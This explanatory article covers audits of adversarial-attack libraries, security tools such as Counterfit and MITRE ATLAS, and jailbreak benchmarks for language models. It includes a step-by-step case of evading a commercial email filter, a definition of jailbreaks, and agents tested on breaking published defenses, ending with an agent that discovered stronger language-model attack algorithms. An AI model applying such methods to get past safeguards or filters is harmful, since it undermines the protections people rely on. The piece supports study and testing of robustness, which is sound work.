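| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 3% |

Other researchers had already broken most of these defenses, so the results mainly confirm that the checks would have caught known mistakes. Deep neural rejection is the exception, because nobody had found it vulnerable before. Four of the seven people who broke it had helped design it.

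Auto-PGD came within two points of the repaired attacks on four of the defenses, but only with the right loss. On the distilled network, it reduced accuracy to 0% with the logit-based loss but only to 99% with cross-entropy. JPEG compression has no usable gradient, so Auto-PGD had to attack an undefended model and rely on the adversarial examples transferring to the defended one.

The checks also raised doubts about six stronger models, most of them from RobustBench. With no limit on the perturbation, Auto-PGD still failed on at least two of the ten images tried for each model. Pintor and colleagues therefore called the published evaluations unreliable. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because an attack that gets stuck far from the image may still give accurate results at 8/255, and they did not present a better attack on any of the six models.

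### Whether the libraries have fixed the fault

Pintor and colleagues found the fault in CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. They wrote that every defense tested with this code should be retested once the fault was fixed.

CleverHans has not released a fix. Version 4.0.0, which failed the audit, was still the newest package on Anaconda, a software distribution site, in April 2026. Foolbox has had one release since the audit. The release notes, reproduced by Safety CLI, list a wrapper for averaging gradients and a version of the momentum method, but no change to what PGD returns.

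ART and Torchattacks have both had several releases since the audit, but it is unclear whether any release fixed the fault. Users of any of the four libraries can avoid it by wrapping the model in code that records every point the attack tries and keeps the best one.

### AttackBench and its optimality score

The second audit compared attacks with each other rather than looking for one particular fault. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks. Each version of an attack's code counts once for each norm it supports, so a library's PGD counts twice if it supports both L2 and L∞. The code came from Foolbox, CleverHans, ART, Torchattacks, DeepRobust and AdvLib, and from the attacks' inventors where they had published it.

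All 102 ran on five CIFAR-10 networks, and 35 of the better ones also ran on four ImageNet networks. One network in each group had no defense. The rules were the same for every attack:

1. Use the default settings, except where an attack's default number of steps is far too large for the test.
2. Stop after 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model for each image, which is enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps.
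3. Record the smallest successful perturbation seen at any point, whatever the attack itself returns.
4. Run fixed-budget attacks at ten values of ε in turn, doubling ε after a failure and halving it after a success, then narrowing the range by binary search.

Because of the third rule, the last-point fault does not affect the scores, so AttackBench measures each library's code at its best.

To judge an attack, Cinà and colleagues combine all the attacks and keep the smallest perturbation found for each image. They then compare the curve of robust accuracy against ε for one attack with the curve for the combination. Let ρ be the model's accuracy on clean images, let ε₀ be the budget at which the combined attack reaches zero accuracy, and let A be the area under a curve from 0 to ε₀. The optimality of attack a is

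$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}}.$$

An attack that matches the combination on every image scores 100%, and one that finds no adversarial examples within ε₀ scores zero. The overall score is the average across the networks.

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly and the best known distances are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. Then ε₀ is 0.08 and the area under the best curve is the average distance, 0.05. Another attack finds 0.02, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. Its curve is cut off at 0.08, so the last distance counts as 0.08 and the area is 0.06. The score is (0.08 − 0.06)/(0.08 − 0.05), or 67%.

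The score is sensitive to unusually robust images. If a fifth image has a best known distance of 0.80, ε₀ rises to 0.80 and the areas become 0.20 and 0.212, even if the weaker attack fails on the new image. The weaker attack's score is then 0.588/0.60, or 98%, although it did no better on the first four images. Attacks with similar high scores may therefore still differ in strength, but a very low score is still strong evidence of a weak attack.

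No attack reached 100% on average. The targeted version of Auto-PGD scored highest in L∞ on CIFAR-10, with 97.6%, followed by the untargeted version with 97.5% and Foolbox's BIM with 94.6%. FGSM scored 62.9%. These results support running several attacks together, as AutoAttack and the 2026 ensembles do.

### The same attack in different libraries

The table compares the libraries using AttackBench's results for single networks. It gives the average optimality in L2 over the five CIFAR-10 networks, rounded to whole percentages.

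| Attack | Foolbox | CleverHans | ART | Torchattacks | AdvLib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM without the sign, scaled for L2 | 38 | 38 | 38 | – | – |
| DeepFool | 41 | – | 32 | – | – |
| BIM | 88 | – | 23 | – | – |
| PGD | 80 | – | 82 | 83 | 55 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 79 | 78 | 69 | 65 | 82 |
| Auto-PGD | – | – | 72 | 63 | 91 |

The libraries give similar results for the one-step attack, which leaves little room for differences, but their results differ much more for the stronger attacks. A paper's test of robustness to BIM in L2 would have been far weaker with ART than with Foolbox.

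No library is best for every attack. AdvLib has the highest scores for Carlini and Wagner's attack and Auto-PGD but the lowest for PGD. Its main developer, Jérôme Rony, is also one of AttackBench's two lead authors, so AdvLib's good results deserve extra scrutiny, although the code and rules are public.

The differences are smaller in L∞, the norm that most papers use. Five versions of PGD scored between 93.4% and 95.0% on a network with a certified defense, and between 85.1% and 97.3% on an adversarially trained one. All five versions of FGSM scored 51.8% on the k-winners-take-all network.

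Some of the gaps come from inefficient use of forward and backward passes. ART's version of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack computes the gradients of two logits separately, though one combined computation would be enough. It used about 1,500 backward passes and fewer than 500 forward passes, so it completed about half as many steps as the cap allows.

Torchattacks' Auto-PGD has a more serious problem. When given images in batches, it stopped after a single forward pass and computed no gradients. Its 5.2% success rate on the undefended CIFAR-10 network was just the network's ordinary error rate. When given one image at a time, it succeeded on 98.5% of images in L∞, the same as the inventors' code. The algorithm is therefore sound, and the fault must lie in how it handles batches or interacts with the benchmark's counter.

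Cinà and colleagues also found attacks that crash. For example, Torchattacks' DeepFool can crash when it tries to access a class that does not exist. Users will notice a crash, but an attack that stops early just returns a high robust accuracy.

### Auto-PGD in ART and in its inventors' code

The largest gap Cinà and colleagues discuss is for Auto-PGD in L1 on CIFAR-10, where the original code scored 90.9% and ART's about 26%. They traced the gap to the default number of random starting points at each ε, which is five in ART and one in the original.

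Ten values of ε share the cap of 2,000 passes, so each gets about 200. With five starts, one value can use up to 1,000, so the cap may run out after two of the ten. ART's version still fooled the networks on 98.8% of images, but with much larger changes than necessary, as expected if the search ended early.

The gap therefore partly reflects the benchmark's rule. Someone who tests a model at a single ε without a cap gains from the four extra starts, because the attack keeps a success from any start. In L2, where the same default applies, ART's version scored about 96% on two of the five networks, close to the original. The 90.9% also came from a variant that the inventors had adapted to L1. AdvLib's ordinary version is a fairer comparison, and its average of about 81% is still far above ART's score.

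The auditors' own summary in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) attributes the 90.9% to AdvLib, but the original tables list it for the inventors' code.

On ImageNet it was the inventors' code that did badly:

| Auto-PGD on ImageNet | Inventors' code | AdvLib |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 36.2% | 95.9% |
| L∞ | 39.1% | 97.0% |

The inventors' version of Auto-PGD uses cross-entropy loss by default, and AdvLib's version uses DLR. But the loss may not explain everything, since the two versions scored 93% and 91% in L2 on CIFAR-10. The problem affects AutoAttack users less, because AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with both losses.

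The audits weaken CleverHans's promise of comparable results. If two papers use different implementations of the same attack, their results may differ by more than the defenses do. Even if they use the same release of a library, it may have a fault that favors one defense over another. The ImageNet results show that copying the inventors' code does not solve this either. Cinà and colleagues advised in 2025 against relying on ready-made attacks without checking them, especially where a regulator will use the results.

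Most of the evidence comes from one group of researchers. Five people took part in both audits, including Pintor and Biggio, who had helped write AdversariaLib in 2013. Their code is public, and anyone can check the last-point fault by reading a few lines of a library's PGD code.

### Who maintains the libraries in 2026

Researchers still treat these libraries as the standard tools. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) lists ART, CleverHans and Foolbox among the main toolboxes, and criticizes most such tools for generating attacks without helping users compare them. Yet only ART has had a release since March 2024.

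| Library | Latest release | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 4.0.0 | PyTorch, TensorFlow 2, JAX |
| Foolbox | 3.3.4, March 2024 | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX |
| Torchattacks | 3.5.1, October 2023 | PyTorch |
| ART | 1.20.1, July 2025 | PyTorch, TensorFlow 2, Keras, scikit-learn and others |

CleverHans's README describes the library as "under continual development" and says that attacks for PyTorch have priority. But when Ecosyste.ms checked the repository in April 2025, nobody had changed the code for a year. An undated page by Wenink, *CleverHans*, names Goodfellow and Papernot as the main maintainers. The TensorFlow 1 code that many early papers used is available only in version 3.1.0 and earlier.

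Foolbox depended heavily on Jonas Rauber, who made about 1,020 of its 1,437 code changes, according to Ecosyste.ms. The site found no new changes in the year to June 2026. Pintor, Demetrio and Rony, who worked on the audits, also contributed to Foolbox. Its automatic tests use a version of PyTorch from 2021, but people still downloaded the package almost 14,000 times in a month.

Torchattacks has a single maintainer. DepScope's package-rating page, *torchattacks*, gives the library 39 points out of 100, with none for maintenance, and advises caution.

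IBM donated ART to the Linux Foundation, but IBM's team still leads its development, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*. The Linux Foundation's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page lists contributors from 126 organizations and three active maintainers who can approve changes. It rates the project's health as only "fair", mainly because development has been slow, and gives a median response time of 30 days.

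Recent work on ART extends beyond standard attacks on image classifiers. ART 1.20.0 added newer YOLO models, which locate objects in pictures, and a robustness score based on generative models, according to NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0*. It also dropped TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, and any attacks that worked only with them. Researchers who want to repeat an old experiment with those frameworks therefore need an old release, with any bugs it had.

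ART also has an ordinary security flaw. Release Alert's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists a vulnerability, rated 9.8 out of 10, in every version up to 1.20.1. A component for running tests on the Kubeflow platform loads model files without restricting their contents, so a malicious file could run its own code on the computer of someone testing the model's robustness.

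## Security tools and language-model testing, 2019 to 2026

People outside image research also began to use the attack libraries. A US military program supported work on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), and Microsoft built a tool for security staff on top of it. When testing shifted mainly to language models, researchers kept the public benchmark format, but they no longer had a norm to measure the size of a perturbation or a simple way to check whether an attack had succeeded.

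### DARPA's GARD program

In February 2019, DARPA (2019), the research agency of the US Defense Department, announced a program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). The agency complained that existing defenses protected only against particular attacks chosen in advance. It also objected, in its program description, *GARD*, that robustness tests often relied on "simplistic measures that may not be relevant to security". It wanted a test bed for trying defenses in realistic scenarios.

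DARPA credits GARD's researchers, who came from IBM, Google Research, MITRE, the University of Chicago and the company Two Six Technologies, with four products:

- Armory, the test bed.
- ART.
- APRICOT, a set of images for studying printed patches that fool object detectors.
- A self-study course from Google, with simplified defenses for students to break.

IBM released ART in 2018, before GARD existed, so the program can only have funded later work on it. *Armory*, the program's test bed, was new, but its developers built it on ART, so it shared attack code with the research whose measures DARPA had criticized. Its attack scenarios could still differ. For example, an attacker with a printed patch changes a small area as much as necessary and leaves the rest of the picture alone. No L∞ budget describes this kind of change. GARD has since ended, and the Armory repository has been read-only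 since 2024.

### Counterfit and the old names

In May 2021, Microsoft released Counterfit, a free command-line tool for testing the security of machine-learning systems. It had started as a collection of scripts, each written to attack a single model. In an earlier Microsoft survey, 25 of 28 organizations said they lacked the right tools for this work.

Counterfit mostly runs attacks written by others. According to Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021), the first release wrapped ART and TextAttack, a library of attacks on models that process text. Users pick a target and an attack by name, much as in Metasploit, a toolkit for breaking into computer systems. They can use default, random or custom settings.

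The attack list in Microsoft's *Counterfit* resembles that of CleverHans. It includes `carlini`, `deepfool`, `saliency_map` (JSMA) and `projected_gradient_descent_numpy`, along with the Boundary Attack and the elastic net attack, but not FGSM, BIM or L-BFGS. Embrace the Red's *Using Microsoft Counterfit to create adversarial examples for Husky AI* attributes the early absence of FGSM to Microsoft's focus on attacks that don't need the model's weights. In December 2021 Microsoft added white-box attacks, attacks that steal a model or recover its training data, and ordinary distortions such as blur or an emoji pasted over the picture.

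Counterfit's attack name `carlini` is as ambiguous as "C&W" because it specifies neither the norm nor the kind of attack. Counterfit also offers `carlini` and `deepfool` for tabular data, and one of its targets is a credit-card fraud model. A small change to a card payment is hard to define because the distance between two payments combines fields that may have different units.

Security testers need less from an attack than researchers do, because one successful input proves that a system is vulnerable, even if a better attack would have found a smaller change. A scan that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the system is secure, as is a high score in CleverHans. A bug in ART's code could also affect the scan.

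### ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy

Microsoft recommended using Counterfit with the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalog of attacks that it had released in October 2020 with MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) introduced the catalog, which was modeled on ATT&CK, MITRE's list of the methods that hackers use against ordinary computer networks. MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* lists Papernot of CleverHans among its contributors. MITRE later renamed the catalog ATLAS.

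A September 2020 draft, *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020), sorts attacks by what the attacker is trying to do, such as evading a model, poisoning it or stealing it. The draft also includes case studies. In one, two researchers got past an email filter made by the company Proofpoint:

1. They collected the scores that the filter wrote into email headers.
2. They used the scores to train a copy of the filter.
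3. They searched for emails that the copy rated well.
4. They used what they had learned to write malicious emails that the real filter let through.

This attack resembles the substitute-model attack in CleverHans, but it targeted a commercial product and had no limit on how much the input could change. It also fits Gilmer and colleagues' point that spammers have no original to stay close to. In another case study, which involved no adversarial examples, an outsider got into the source code of Clearview AI, a face recognition company, because the company had misconfigured its code repository.

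MITRE warns in the July 2026 version of *ATLAS* (2026) that an adversary could use the CleverHans, ART and Foolbox libraries in attacks, although their developers meant them for research. MITRE's *Craft Adversarial Data* lists white-box optimization, black-box optimization, black-box transfer and manual modification as ways to make adversarial data. These categories depend mainly on the attacker's access to the model, as do those that Brendel, Rauber and Bethge proposed in 2017.

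In March 2023, MITRE (2023) and Microsoft announced Arsenal, a plug-in that carries out ATLAS techniques using Counterfit as its attack library. A security analyst who runs an ATLAS technique through Arsenal may therefore be using ART's version of an attack from 2016 without knowing the attack's name.

NIST, the US standards institute, drafted a separate taxonomy in 2019 to provide a common vocabulary for future standards. The draft classifies attacks, defenses and consequences, and includes a glossary. NIST says it built on earlier surveys of the field. It approved a later edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), in March 2025.

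MITRE has extended ATLAS to language models and to agents, which are models that can take actions on their own. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and a move to monthly updates.

### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

A jailbreak, the closest thing to an adversarial example for a chatbot, is an input that gets around the model's safety training and obtains a harmful answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) names HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, as benchmarks that standardize tests of protection against jailbreaks.

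These benchmarks are similar in format to RobustBench, but they use a fixed list of harmful behaviors instead of test images, so that different papers can report results for the same requests. JailbreakBench also has a stated threat model, a leaderboard and a stored collection of attacks. It shares an author, Edoardo Debenedetti, with RobustBench.

AutoAttack computes a new perturbation for every model, whereas a stored jailbreak is fixed text. Replaying a stored jailbreak on a new model is therefore a transfer test, and a low success rate may mean only that the text was written for a different model.

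Image benchmarks also rely on a norm, which has no good substitute in language-model testing. Someone who wants a harmful answer can word the request in any way and at any length. Even when there is an original sentence, counting the changed words does not measure the change in meaning, since deleting the word "not" can reverse it. Without a norm and a perturbation budget ε, researchers cannot measure a minimum perturbation or plot robust accuracy against ε. They also cannot use the 2019 guide's check that every attack must succeed once the budget is large enough. A benchmark can limit the attacker's queries or computing time, but these limits do not restrict how far the input may differ from an ordinary one.

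The test of success is harder as well. For an image, a program compares the predicted label with the correct one. For a jailbreak, someone has to decide whether the answer is actually harmful, and the benchmarks automate this decision. The grader, usually another language model, is called a judge. Suppose an attack truly succeeds on a share s of the behaviors, and the judge recognizes a share t of the successes but also counts a share f of the failures as successes. The measured success rate is then

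$$m = t\,s + f\,(1-s).$$

With t = 90% and f = 5%, a true rate of 50% gives a measured rate of 47.5%, but a true rate of 2% gives 6.7%, more than three times the true value. The same judge can therefore slightly understate a weak model's rate while greatly overstating a strong model's.

Judge errors undermine the rule of running many attacks and keeping the best result for each input. The rule works for images because a program can reliably check whether an attack succeeded. But if 20 attacks all fail on every behavior and the judge independently mistakes 5% of failures for successes, it will report at least one success on 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of the behaviors. Running more attacks would increase this error.

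*AdversaBench* (2026) uses several judges and has another model decide when they disagree. Requiring three judges to agree on a success would reduce the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.01% if their mistakes were independent, but it would also reduce the share of real successes they recognize from 90% to 73%. Judges trained on similar text probably share some mistakes, so false alarms would fall by less than this.

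The lesson of the image defenses also applied to language models. In 2025, researchers found that language-model defenses that had withstood fixed lists of attacks mostly failed against attackers who adapted to them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* notes this finding too.

### AutoAdvExBench

Researchers can still easily and reliably check whether an attack on an image defense has succeeded, so breaking these defenses is a convenient way to measure what language models can do. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues, including Tramèr and Debenedetti, tested whether a language model could break published defenses unaided.

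The team started from 612,495 papers and narrowed them to 211 that presented distinct defenses with public code. Most of that code still would not run after a few hours of work, often because it depended on outdated libraries. This left 51 implementations from 46 papers. The team added 24 simplified defenses from Google's self-study course, which DARPA lists among GARD's products.

For each defense, the language model receives the code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may alter each image. It must return altered images within that limit, which is 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attack succeeds if it reduces the defense's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean images.

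General-purpose coding agents broke none of the real defenses, so Carlini and colleagues built an agent that works in four steps. The table shows how many of the 51 real defenses it got through using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Step | Defenses |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly on an image | 31 |
| Make the whole computation differentiable | 22 |
| Attack it with FGSM | 13 |
| Extend FGSM to an iterative attack such as PGD | 11 |

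Here the agent uses FGSM only to check that the gradient points in a useful direction before it tries a stronger attack. This is a more limited use than in the CleverHans model sentence.

Most of the failures happened before any attack began. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version lacks. Excluding those 16 raises Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate from 11 of 51 to 11 of 35, or 31%. When a defense masked its gradients and the iterative attack stalled, the agent never found the right fix. In one case it used the sum of the image's pixels as a substitute gradient.

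Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published better results at a conference that July:

| Attacker | Exercise-style defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The 13% is approximate because the first version of the paper gives the number of broken defenses as six in one place and nine in another. The gap between the two columns is still large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses, so scores on tidy practice code poorly predicted performance on real defenses.

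Tramèr and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated, and the first results did not contradict them. The agent could sometimes get someone else's code to run and apply PGD to it, which is a large part of the work, but it could not repair a misleading gradient. The models might also have seen published attacks that broke some of the defenses during training, although giving a model the attack paper did not help much.

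All of these models are well out of date, and their scores are a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026. The latest model on the benchmark's public results page, Carlini's *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The nearest later result, from *Claudini* (2026), is for a different task. An AI agent working by itself discovered language-model attack algorithms that outperformed existing ones.
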